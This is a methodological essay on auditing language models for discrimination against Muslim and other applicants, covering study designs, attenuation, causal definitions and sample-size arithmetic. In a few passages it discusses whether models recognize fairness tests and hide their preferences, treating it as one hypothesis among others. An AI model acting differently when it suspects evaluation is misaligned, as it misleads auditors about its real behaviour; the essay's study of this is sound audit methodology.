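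Hiding the identities increased decisions against the person by 4.4 percentage points on average. The researchers' explanation is that models are more careful when a prompt looks like a fairness test. For Muslims, the balance of decisions became less favorable in 10 of the 13 models in the main analysis. (The researchers left out the fourteenth because it usually refused to answer when identities were stated.)

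The 10-to-3 split is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time (*p* = 0.092). The audit tested eight groups, which makes an uneven split in at least one of them more likely by chance. Several of the models also come from the same developers, so the 13 results are not all independent.

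A more basic problem is that the shift affected everyone. The table shows averages across the 13 models. The last column gives the change in net bias in percentage points. Net bias is the rate of decisions moving in the person's favor minus the rate moving against them.

| Group | Against, identity stated | Against, identity hidden | Change in net bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.9% | 15.2% | −3.6 |
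| Black | 10.5% | 13.8% | −3.3 |
| Hispanic | 11.7% | 17.4% | −5.0 |
| Muslim | 8.1% | 12.4% | −3.1 |
| White | 10.1% | 14.6% | −2.9 |

Hiding identity made decisions less favorable to Muslims by 3.1 points and to White people by 2.9. Only the 0.2-point difference between those changes could indicate a hidden bias against Muslims relative to White people, and it is negligible. Muslims had the lowest rate of decisions against them in both conditions.

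The finding for Muslims also depends on the wording of the dilemmas. When the researchers repeated the test without describing the consequences of each action, six models became less favorable to Muslims, five became more favorable and two did not change. The average net bias moved only from −0.2 to −0.6 points.

"Harmful" is also used narrowly here, to mean harmful to the person in the dilemma, who behaves badly in 64 of the 100 cases. Reporting the bullying teacher counts as harmful, although most people would probably call it the right decision. An increase in such decisions does not by itself make a model less fair, but a larger increase for some groups than for others would.

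The audit also treats "Muslim" as a race, alongside Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. Nobody in the dilemmas can be both Black and Muslim, and there are no Christians or Jews for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this mixes two kinds of identity, so the results cannot separate the effect of religion from that of origin.

### Could the puzzle itself cause the shift?

The hidden condition both removes the labels and makes the model solve a logic puzzle before answering. The extra work might change the answer regardless of anyone's identity.

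Nearly all the models inferred the identities correctly almost every time, and excluding their mistakes did not change the results. This rules out misread identities as the explanation, but having to infer them could still have affected the results.

The researchers then signaled identity through first names and gave six models equally difficult but unrelated puzzles about the people's favorite numbers and letters. In three smaller models, these puzzles reproduced 85% to 100% of the original shift, so solving a puzzle probably explains most of it. The puzzles reproduced only 19% of the shift in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash, while Grok 4.1 Fast shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that the missing label was the main cause in the more advanced models.

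That conclusion does not follow from the test. The prompts with the unrelated puzzle also used names instead of stating anyone's race or religion. If removing the label were enough to change DeepSeek's and Gemini's decisions, those decisions should have changed here too, but they barely did. A better control would add the unrelated puzzle to prompts that state everyone's identity, so that the puzzle was the only difference from the stated condition.

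Results from a version with names and no puzzle are inconclusive. Net bias became less favorable in nine of the 14 models and more favorable in five, a split that could easily be chance. Gemini's net bias fell by 29 points with names alone, but by only 1 point with names and an unrelated puzzle. There is no obvious reason an unrelated puzzle would remove nearly all the effect of the names, so the measurements may be unstable. Gemma-2-9B's net bias also ranged from −30 to +13 points across three phrasings of the same question, although that test used only 20 dilemmas.

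The audit shows that the format of a prompt can change a model's decisions. It provides little evidence that leaving religion to be inferred exposes a bias against Muslims, and the researchers say it remains an open question whether its findings apply to names and other natural cues.

### Testing the two cues on a résumé

A hiring audit could compare stated and inferred religion without a puzzle. The auditor would write two versions for each religion, one with a sentence in the cover letter stating the applicant's religion and one with a volunteer role that only implies it. The comparison applicant needs the same two versions, for example a sentence stating that the applicant is Christian and an equivalent role at a church. The auditor would keep the name the same throughout. The effect of leaving religion to be inferred is then the difference between two paired gaps:

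(Muslim − Christian, inferred) − (Muslim − Christian, stated)

A clearly negative result means that the model treats Muslims worse, relative to Christians, when it has to infer their religion than when they state it. An audit using only stated religion would then understate the problem. If the result is near zero, the model could still be penalizing Muslims equally under both cues, so the auditor needs to report both gaps as well as the difference. The gap for inferred religion usually matters more to applicants, since few state their religion.

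## Résumés without names: the Singapore test of languages, clubs and volunteering

Some employers delete names, the detail that most audits vary, from applications before screening them. But languages, clubs and volunteer work usually stay on the résumé and can reveal religion at least as clearly as a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how 18 language models respond to such details on résumés in Singapore, where about 74% of residents are Chinese, 14% Malay and 9% Indian. They studied ethnicity and gender, not religion, but almost all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, so the results are also relevant to how models treat Muslim applicants.

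### How the researchers built the résumés

Tan and colleagues collected 100 job advertisements in 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular ethnicity or language. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé without a name for each advertisement. Each applicant had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that extra details could raise the score as well as lower it.

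They then added four lines listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five sets of these lines for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. One Malay man's résumé says he speaks English, Malay and basic Arabic, belongs to the Malay Cultural Society, directs traffic at a mosque and rides motorcycles. One Chinese man's says he speaks English and Mandarin, leads the hardware side of a robotics club, repairs electronics as a volunteer and builds computers. Each job had these 40 résumés plus a neutral one without the added lines, all with the same education and work history. That made 4,100 résumés across all the jobs.

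The models judged the résumés in two ways. In direct comparison, a model picked a marked résumé or its neutral version, or declared a tie, which counted as half a win. The researchers ran each comparison with the résumés in both orders. In the score-and-shortlist test, the model scored each résumé on its own, from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for the job.

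### What the models recognized and preferred

To check whether the markers revealed each applicant's ethnicity and gender, Tan and colleagues asked models to guess both. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which equals 1 when there are no missed or mistaken identifications and falls with either. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Language alone was enough to reveal ethnicity, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring about 0.97 when given only the language line and 0.13 when given no markers. It needed the activities and hobbies to guess gender.

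The researchers always removed the language line last, so the models never had to identify anyone from clubs and volunteering alone. The test doesn't show whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting the languages, or how much a mosque role reveals by itself.

In direct comparison, the Chinese versions did best and the Malay and Indian versions worst. The table shows how often each group beat the neutral résumé when the prompt did not ask for an explanation.

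| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male (25 jobs) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female (25 jobs) | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced (50 jobs) | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

All four groups beat the neutral résumé more than half the time, probably because it was missing a whole section. Malay and Indian markers helped an applicant compared with listing nothing, but they helped less than Chinese markers did, by four to five percentage points on average across the 100 jobs. That gap matters when applicants compete with each other.

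In the score-and-shortlist test, Chinese men again ranked highest on average, and Malay women ranked lowest. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Some of that gap is noise, because chance alone would put one of the eight groups first and another last.

The 18 models ranked the groups in far more similar orders than chance would produce, and this agreement is better evidence of bias. But the models were all tested on the same 40 sets of markers, so their agreement shows that they respond alike to these sets. A Malay applicant with different hobbies might fare differently.

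Tan and colleagues also describe minority women as the most disadvantaged. That is true of the scores, where men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, but in direct comparison, Malay and Indian women ranked above Malay and Indian men.

Asking for a short explanation before the answer did not reliably narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparison and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the scoring test. According to the abstract, explanations may amplify bias, but the data do not establish this either. The gap shrank in nine models and grew in nine in direct comparison, and it shrank in eight and grew in ten in the scoring test.

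#### Is Mandarin a qualification?

A robotics club may suggest technical ability, so some of the Chinese advantage could reflect apparent skills rather than ethnicity. To test this, Tan and colleagues repeated the direct comparison on four models, adding only the language line to each résumé. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from under 1 point for Mistral Small to 13 points for GPT-5 mini.

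This means the clubs and hobbies can't be the whole explanation, but Mandarin is itself a skill. In a country where three-quarters of the population is Chinese, an employer might value it for dealing with customers even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. The Caucasian versions pose a related problem because they list three languages, while most of the Malay versions list two. An auditor could test whether Mandarin's advantage comes from its usefulness with customers by comparing jobs with and without customer contact. If it does, the advantage should be much smaller for jobs without customers.

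### Which markers were religious

About a fifth of the 40 marker sets mention a religious activity or festival, and all of them belong to Malay or Indian applicants.

| Group | Sets with a religious activity | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Malay men | 2 of 5 | Crowd control at Friday prayers; directing traffic at a mosque |
| Malay women | 1 of 5 | Office help for women's classes at a mosque |
| Indian men | 2 of 5 | Crowd control at Thaipusam, a Hindu festival; sound equipment for temple events |
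| Indian women | 3 of 5 | Cooking at a temple; singing at temple prayers; drawings for the Hindu festival Deepavali |
| Chinese men and women | 0 of 10 | None |
| Caucasian men and women | 0 of 10 | None |

Some other Malay sets contain weaker hints, such as a blog about modest fashion. No applicant volunteers at a church or a Buddhist temple. The two groups with religious markers did worst, but they also differ from the other groups in language, clubs and hobbies, so one cannot tell from the results whether religion contributed.

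Comparing the three mosque sets with the other seven Malay sets would not settle the question. The man who helps at Friday prayers practises a martial art and follows cage fighting, while another Malay man plays sepak takraw (a sport like volleyball, played with the feet) and organizes street soccer. Any difference in their scores could come from the sports.

The recognition test does not help much either, because the prompt covered gender and ethnicity but not religion. A model that identifies an applicant as Malay could infer that the applicant is Muslim, but Tan and colleagues did not check whether any model did.

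For Malays, it may be impossible to separate religious affiliation from ethnicity, because a Malay Christian would be so unusual in Singapore that a model might react to the rarity itself. An auditor can still vary religiosity by replacing "traffic marshal at a mosque" with "traffic marshal at a community center" and leaving the other lines unchanged. But as in the five-country European experiment, the mosque adds little information if the model already assumes that every Malay is Muslim.

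Indian applicants offer a better test of religious affiliation. Singapore's Tamil speakers include Hindus, Muslims and Christians, so an auditor could give otherwise identical Tamil-speaking applicants the same volunteer job at a temple, a mosque or a church. Adding a version with the same job at a community center would show whether the model penalizes religious volunteering in general.

### A name, an affiliation and a language in one bundle

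Keita and colleagues also changed several cues at once, but one of them was the name. They turned each of 2,484 anonymized résumés into twelve, with a man's and a woman's version for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Arab applicants. They varied the name, title, pronouns and a clause about the applicant's affiliations. For Arab, Asian and Hispanic applicants, that clause also listed a language. Women's résumés described the applicant with words such as "empathetic" and men's with words such as "decisive."

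The researchers checked 504 of these versions by asking four models which group each applicant belonged to. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended in 98.5% to 100% of answers. They identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones as intended, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The White clause mentions an alumni network and volunteer mentoring, which could apply to applicants from almost any group.

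A gap between the Arab and White versions would therefore mostly show how the models treat applicants they recognize as Arab compared with applicants whose group they cannot identify. It would not measure how the models treat Muslims, since many Arab Americans are Christian and the researchers did not ask about religion.

High recognition also does not show which cue a model reacted to. If a model gives the Arab version a lower salary estimate, it may have reacted to the name, the language or the organizations in the clause, which could sound less relevant to the job than an alumni network. Each group has only one clause, so even testing thousands of résumés cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording. Keita and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results for race were less consistent across models than their results for gender.

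All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. For gender, the researchers did separate the cues, by varying the descriptive words independently of the name, title and pronouns in a further experiment on 300 résumés. The descriptive words affected the estimates in all eight combinations of model and prompt. The name, title and pronouns did so in four, accounting for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in those cases. Attributing the whole gap to them would therefore overstate their effect by a factor of about two to three.

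The same approach would work for Arab applicants. An auditor could pair an Arab name with a neutral clause and a majority name with the Arab clause, then compare both with the full bundle.

### How weak signals shrink the gap

Perception checks matter because a screener cannot react to a signal it misses. An auditor who knows how often the screener detects the signal can easily work out the size of this problem.

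Let p_A be the chance that the screener reads version A of a résumé, with the mosque role, as belonging to a Muslim, and let p_B be that chance for version B, with the secular role. Let M be the average outcome when the screener thinks the applicant is Muslim and N the average outcome when it does not. If the role affects the outcome in no other way:

Average for A = p_A × M + (1 − p_A) × N

Average for B = p_B × M + (1 − p_B) × N

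Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

Paired gap = (p_A − p_B) × (M − N)

The paired gap is q times the effect of the model inferring that a candidate is Muslim, where q is how much the signal raises the chance of that inference. The gap therefore shrinks toward zero as the signal gets weaker, which statisticians call attenuation.

For example, suppose a model classifies 65% of the mosque versions and 5% of the secular versions as Muslim, so q is 0.6. It advances 40% of the applicants it classifies as Muslim and 50% of the others, a penalty of 10 percentage points. It therefore advances 43.5% of the mosque versions and 49.5% of the secular ones, so the paired gap is only 6 points. Dividing 6 by 0.6 recovers the 10-point penalty. The same division adjusts Acquisti and Fong's result for the share of employers who searched for the candidates online.

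The division gives the wrong answer if the signal also affects the score for reasons other than religion. Suppose the mosque role makes an applicant look dependable, which adds 2 points however the model treats religion, and the secular role does not. The gap falls to 4 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives a penalty of 6.7 points instead of 10.

Measuring q is also hard. An auditor usually asks the model for the applicant's religion in a separate request, and the question may prompt an inference that the model would not make while screening. If so, the measured q is too high and the corrected penalty is too small. The auditor should also report the uncorrected gap, which requires no assumption about what the model inferred.

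### Caste surnames in India

Attenuation also makes null results harder to interpret. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on résumés for 14 jobs in India. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, disadvantaged groups that India's constitution protects, with surnames from outside those groups. They found no statistically significant association between surname type and scores or shortlisting decisions.

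This test covers caste and tribe and does not compare Hindus with Muslims or any other religious group. According to Roy and colleagues, one earlier study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect of caste-associated names in interview transcripts.

The null result could mean that the models treat the groups alike, or that they often fail to connect the surnames with caste. Roy and colleagues asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations. Surnames from the protected groups made up only about 8% to 11% of the answers, though these groups make up 29% of India's population. This shows which names the models tend to produce, but estimating q would require knowing whether they recognize the caste behind a surname on a résumé.

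Some scores differed sharply between names. On the same weakened résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar," who has a protected-group surname, 55 points out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Such pairs suggest that a name alone can change a score a lot, but they are poor evidence of caste bias because the researchers picked them out after seeing the results and also found differences in the other direction.

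### Can identity be separated from its markers?

Attenuation makes sense only if a screener could read the same applicant as Muslim or not, with everything else unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to think about race.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category created by history and institutions, and that it affects what a person's other characteristics mean. An employer may interpret the same high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race, because segregation gave Black and White neighborhoods schools of different quality. Two applicants with the same diploma therefore differ in more than race, and choosing a diploma that means the same for both requires knowledge of that history. Removing everything connected with race would leave only physical signs such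 as skin color, and in her view discrimination law would have no more reason to address a dislike of those signs alone than a dislike of freckles.

Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but only together with a moral judgment that people of different races with these credentials deserve the same treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) later criticized a common way around the problem, which is to define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. The derivation above defines the effect of religion in the same way.

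The objection applies to religion too, perhaps with more force in one respect. Helping at Friday prayers is part of practising Islam as well as a sign to others that someone is Muslim, so an applicant without such activities is a different kind of Muslim applicant. But religion is easier to separate from schooling and work history, which can stay the same when a person converts.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an audit changes a signal of race, such as a name, rather than anyone's race. The signal matters only because the employer takes it as information about the applicant. Society and history determine what counts as a signal of race, but once the auditor has chosen one, the experiment can measure its effect in the ordinary way. This argument is compatible with the view that race is a social construction. *Modeling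 Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) adds that the causal idea behind audits applies equally to religion.

Weinberger's reply seems to defend the method well, but it limits what an auditor can conclude. If a model gives a résumé listing a role at a mosque a lower score than a matched résumé listing a secular role, that does not by itself show that the model scores Muslims lower.

#### Choosing what to hold constant

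Kohler-Hausmann's critics and supporters often assume that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Leavitt (2026) rejects this assumption in *Which Effect of Race?*, using Muslims in France as an example. The experiment with Marie and Khadija Diouf varied only religion. Both women were of Senegalese background, but French arguments about discrimination are mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

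Leavitt's solution is to define a family of effects. Let v and v′ stand for an applicant's other characteristics, such as origin and languages. An effect of religion is then:

Y(Muslim, v) − Y(Christian, v′)

If v and v′ are the same, this is the usual comparison with all else equal. An auditor can also let them differ, giving each applicant the characteristics typical of their group, or hold some fixed and vary others. All of these are causal effects, and a suitably randomized experiment can estimate any of them. The choice can change the result, as it did in Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on American political candidates. Hispanic voters favored Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other characteristics differed in typical ways, but showed no clear preference when those characteristics were equal.

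The Singapore study holds qualifications fixed but lets languages, clubs and hobbies vary with ethnicity. This is a reasonable way to test how a model treats a recognizably Malay résumé. It doesn't give a good estimate of how the model treats typical Malay applicants, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers and gave each set equal weight regardless of how common it is in real life.

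For religion, an auditor should probably run both kinds of test. Holding origin and language equal shows whether the model reacts to the religious signal, and letting them vary shows how the model would treat the Muslim applicants an employer is likely to receive.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

Real groups also differ in education and experience, and a matched audit deliberately removes those differences. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) kept them to measure their effect. It used US population data to generate about 60,900 résumés in five occupations, with education, experience, names and home states varying by gender and race roughly as they do among American workers. It did not test religion.

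They divided the difference in a model's scores between two groups, such as men and women, into three parts:

Total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and work experience count as qualifications, and name and home state count as proxies. The direct effect is what remains after accounting for both. The researchers estimated each part in 120 cases that varied by model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait.

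Both qualifications and proxies contributed in 53 cases. In six cases the only detectable route was through the proxies, and in another six it was through the qualifications. Direct and indirect effects also ran in opposite directions and nearly canceled in six cases, so an audit of total scores would have detected no effect.

The direct effects were probably proxy effects that the analysis failed to capture, perhaps because it grouped variables with many categories, or else estimation errors. Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé did not state or show the applicant's gender or race. They concluded that the models had inferred the trait from details such as names and used it. But a model that infers gender from a name is using a proxy, so the result should be counted as a proxy effect. These résumés contained nothing else that depended on gender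 or race once name, state, education, experience and age were fixed. Testing the method on a model with a known bias would help to settle this, but the researchers have not yet done so.

Applying the method to religion would require data on religion, which the American census survey behind most of these résumés does not include. The auditor would also have to decide which details are qualifications. A degree from an Islamic university is both education and a sign of faith, and a church mission abroad may be an applicant's only management experience. Yu and colleagues accept that their own way of separating qualifications from proxies is one of several possible. In the Singapore study, GPT-5 mini's 13-point gap between languages would count as an effect of qualifications if Mandarin is useful in the job, and otherwise as an effect of a proxy.

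## How large an audit must be: the 2026 test in hiring, lending and triage

Several audits described so far found no significant gap, which means little unless the auditor can state the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran calculated this for their own results in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They tested race and gender, not religion, but their methods and mistakes are useful for planning an audit of religious discrimination.

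The 2026 test was meant to check a finding about charitable aid. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge 600 requests for money and found that the direction of bias depended on the format of the question. When models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones. When models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White ones. If the same reversal happened in hiring, it might explain why audits of the same models disagree.

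### Three domains, three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public set of test cases. They gave each profile 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders, which made 480 versions per domain. They sent 40,726 requests in all to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

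The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. Some groups contained the same application under four names, one for each race. In others, the four applications differed in quality, which made the test less obvious. In these groups, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list.

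The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in every domain and format. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the reversal did not appear. The table shows some of the results for Black applicants compared with White applicants, with positive numbers favoring Black applicants.

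| Outcome | Gap | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating (points) | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.064 |
| Lending, rating (points) | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 | 0.042 |
| Triage, rating (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 | 0.026 |
| Hiring, ranking (positions) | +0.008 | −0.044 to +0.060 | 0.074 |
| Hiring, yes or no (percentage points) | −0.2 | −0.5 to +0.2 | 0.5 |

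The headline seems to understate the rating differences in hiring and lending. Both intervals exclude zero, and the differences favor Black applicants, as they did in Lukk's ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could take this as a small but consistent advantage.

### What a null result rules out

The last column of the table is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the design would find 80% of the time. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below that line about half the time. For the estimate to clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

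Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

In the original hiring rankings this came to 0.251 positions, nearly four times the effect that Lukk reported, so a null result could not count as evidence against Lukk. After seeing the null result, the researchers collected enough extra rankings to bring the figure down to 0.074.

They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Under the usual method, a result passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Both hiring results passed. For ratings, the margin was 0.090 points, Lukk's effect, and the far end of the interval was 0.084. For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions and the far end was 0.052.

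The rating result passed the equivalence test only narrowly, even though the margin was generous. The test makes an advantage as large as Lukk's unlikely, but it is compatible with an advantage of 0.08 points. An equivalence test can show only that an effect is smaller than the margin. If the margin comes from an earlier study, the test shows only whether the new effect is smaller than the old one, so an auditor should instead base the margin on what would matter to applicants.

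As a further check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted disparities (the largest is about half a rank position) but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The smaller ones are closest in size to the effects in dispute. Planting disparities in the results also tests only the statistics, not whether the models registered what the names implied, which the researchers did not measure.

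The yes-or-no results have a different weakness. With 600 decisions for each race and an approval rate of 56%, independent decisions would give a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, but the reported figure is 0.17. This is probably because few of the 12 profiles were borderline, so changing the name almost never changed the decision. If so, the test had little chance of detecting a model that used race only to settle close cases. An auditor should include many borderline applicants.

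In lending and triage, where the minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, the study does not rule out ranking penalties of the size Lukk reported. Its prompts were also very short, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps near zero under simple prompts grew to as much as 12 points when they added details about the employer. The study did not test religion and used names as its only signal, so it gives no reason to expect that these models would treat a mosque volunteer and a church volunteer alike.

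### The order of the list and the obvious test

In the disguised rankings, the first applicant on the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest race or gender gap in the rankings. The data show that order matters, but they do not establish that it matters more than race, because the difference between the two figures could be chance. If an auditor always listed the Christian applicant before the Muslim one, the advantage of being first would look like religious bias.

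Showing a model identical applications side by side causes a more serious problem. When four copies of one application carried names of different races, the models tied all four every time. Lukk found something similar when models divided $10,000 among claimants whose appeals differed only in the name. The typical model always split the money equally. When the appeals also differed in content, it split the money equally in only 2% of the groups that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

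Models may recognize a fairness test and hide their preferences, or they may simply treat identical applications as identical. In support of the first explanation, Lukk notes that models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different reasons for needing it. But the reason for a need is relevant to who should get money, so equal splits would be surprising there. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, four copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied all of those too, which fits the second explanation.

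The researchers also showed models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. The table shows how often the models called it a test of fairness or bias.

| What the model had seen | Multiple-choice question | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application, four races | 100% | 89% |
| One application, four hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, four races | 70% | 2% |
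| Four different applications, same race and gender | 74% | 5% |

The last row contained no racial or gender comparison, yet the models chose "fairness test" 74% of the time when the question offered it as an option. The question evidently suggested the answer, so an auditor who wants to measure how often models recognize a fairness test should ask an open question.

When models rated a single application, none of their open-ended answers mentioned a fairness test. An audit for religious discrimination should therefore submit applications one at a time, or hide the comparison by including other applicants of different quality. Four identical résumés listing a mosque, a church, a synagogue and a temple would probably produce a tie whatever the model's preferences.

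### More requests do not replace more names

An auditor can send a model a million requests cheaply, which makes it tempting to use a few names and repeat them. Suppose an audit compares two groups with K names each. The names within a group have different average results, with a standard deviation of s. The auditor sends m requests per name, and σ is the random variation between requests. Then:

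Standard error of the gap = √[(2/K) × (s² + σ²/m)]

More requests per name shrink the last term toward zero, but variation between names still leaves a standard error of s × √(2/K). If s is 5 percentage points and each group has five names, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the minimum detectable effect cannot fall below 8.9 points. With 50 names per group, the limit is 2.8 points.

The next table adds request noise, assuming yes-or-no decisions with an approval rate near 50%, for which σ is about 50 points.

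| Names per group | Requests per name | Requests per group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.3 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.9 points |

An audit with fifty names and 500 requests does as well as one with five names and 5,000 requests. The figures for five names are also slightly optimistic, because so few names give only a rough estimate of how much results vary from name to name. Allowing for that raises the 8.9-point limit to about 10.

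Psychologists and neuroscientists face the same problem when they show many people the same few pictures. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares using five stimuli per condition to running a study with five people per condition. An auditor who cares only about five particular names can ignore the variation between names, but then the conclusion applies only to those five.

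In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in a startup, varying the founder's name and university. Each run used 5,400 requests but only 36 names, with three male and three female names for each of six origins. In the first run of GPT-4.1, the average investment per name had a standard deviation of 4,643 euros among names of the same origin and gender. Random noise alone would have produced 2,677 euros. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves a true standard deviation between names of about 3,800 euros.

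With six names per origin, the smallest detectable gap between two origins is about 7,500 euros after accounting for differences between names. Treating requests as independent would lower that figure to about 4,300 euros, but even with unlimited requests the actual minimum would be about 6,100. Leaving out a single name reversed at least one origin gap in 13 of 16 runs, although only small gaps reversed. Facchini therefore based the significance tests on names instead of requests.

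Names do not always vary this much. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the standard deviation between names was only 0.004 on a standardized scale, and leaving out any one name barely changed the main results. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) found that race and sex explained nearly all the variation in contact rates between the 76 first names in their experiment with human employers. Names used to signal religion could well vary more, because some signal it much more strongly than others. Mohammed, for example, suggests a Muslim applicant much more strongly than Adam does.

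Researchers of race have long name lists to draw on. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each combination of race and gender. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports about 500 full names per group, but for White men these come from combining 19 first names with 26 surnames. If models react mainly to first names, the effective sample is closer to 19. (Several of the surnames, such as Stoltzfus and Yoder, are common among the Amish, so a list chosen to signal race may also signal religion.)

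### Résumés, advertisements and affiliations

The same reasoning applies to everything the auditor samples from a wider set. If the religious gap varies between résumés, advertisements or volunteer roles, each adds its own error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the errors in model ratings in this way. Repeating requests reduces only the error from variation between requests, and adding test items reduces only the error from variation between items. Error from choices such as the model and its temperature setting does not average out within a single design.

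For a paired audit of Muslim and Christian applicants, the squared standard error of the gap is approximately:

s²(résumés)/R + s²(advertisements)/J + s²(affiliations)/A + s²(names)/K + 2σ²/n

Here R, J, A and K are the numbers of résumés, advertisements, matched affiliations and names, and n is the number of requests for each religion. Each s is the standard deviation of the gap across examples. Résumé quality affects the Muslim and Christian versions equally, so it cancels out of the gap. The gap still varies between résumés if religion matters more for some than for others.

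The effects of names cancel in the same way. If "Sarah Miller" appears with both the mosque and the church, any general effect of that name drops out of the religious gap. Measuring the effect of name origin requires comparing different names, so their individual effects don't cancel. Any audit that crosses names with affiliations will therefore measure the effect of religion more precisely than that of name origin, other things being equal.

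In a religious audit, affiliations are probably the weakest point. If every Muslim applicant is treasurer of the same student association, then A = 1, and the auditor cannot separate a reaction to Islam from a reaction to that association, even with thousands of résumés. The auditor needs many matched roles, such as keeping a charity's accounts, teaching children and organizing meals, each in a Muslim and a Christian version.

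Agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that these other errors are small. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated language-test ratings from three models and four prompts. Five runs of the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.93 out of 1, but the models disagreed about which answers were better. With so few models and prompts, the study could estimate their contribution to the error only very roughly. The interval for differences in severity between models ran from 0.02 to more than 4.

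### Religion combined with gender

An auditor may also want to know whether a model penalizes Muslim men more than Muslim women. This is an interaction effect, and finding one usually takes a much larger audit.

Suppose N applications are split equally among Muslim men, Muslim women, Christian men and Christian women. The overall religious gap compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is:

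√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the gap among men minus the gap among women. It uses four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, an interaction as large as the overall gap needs four times the sample, and an interaction half as large needs sixteen times. Gelman (2023) derives this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and argues that half the size is a sensible default assumption.

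The table applies the rule to a model that penalizes Muslims by 4 points on average. It uses σ = 50 points and counts only request noise. Finding the average penalty itself would take about 4,900 applications.

| Penalty for men | Penalty for women | Interaction | Applications needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 78,400 |
| 6 points | 2 points | 4 points | 19,600 |
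| 8 points | 0 points | 8 points | 4,900 |

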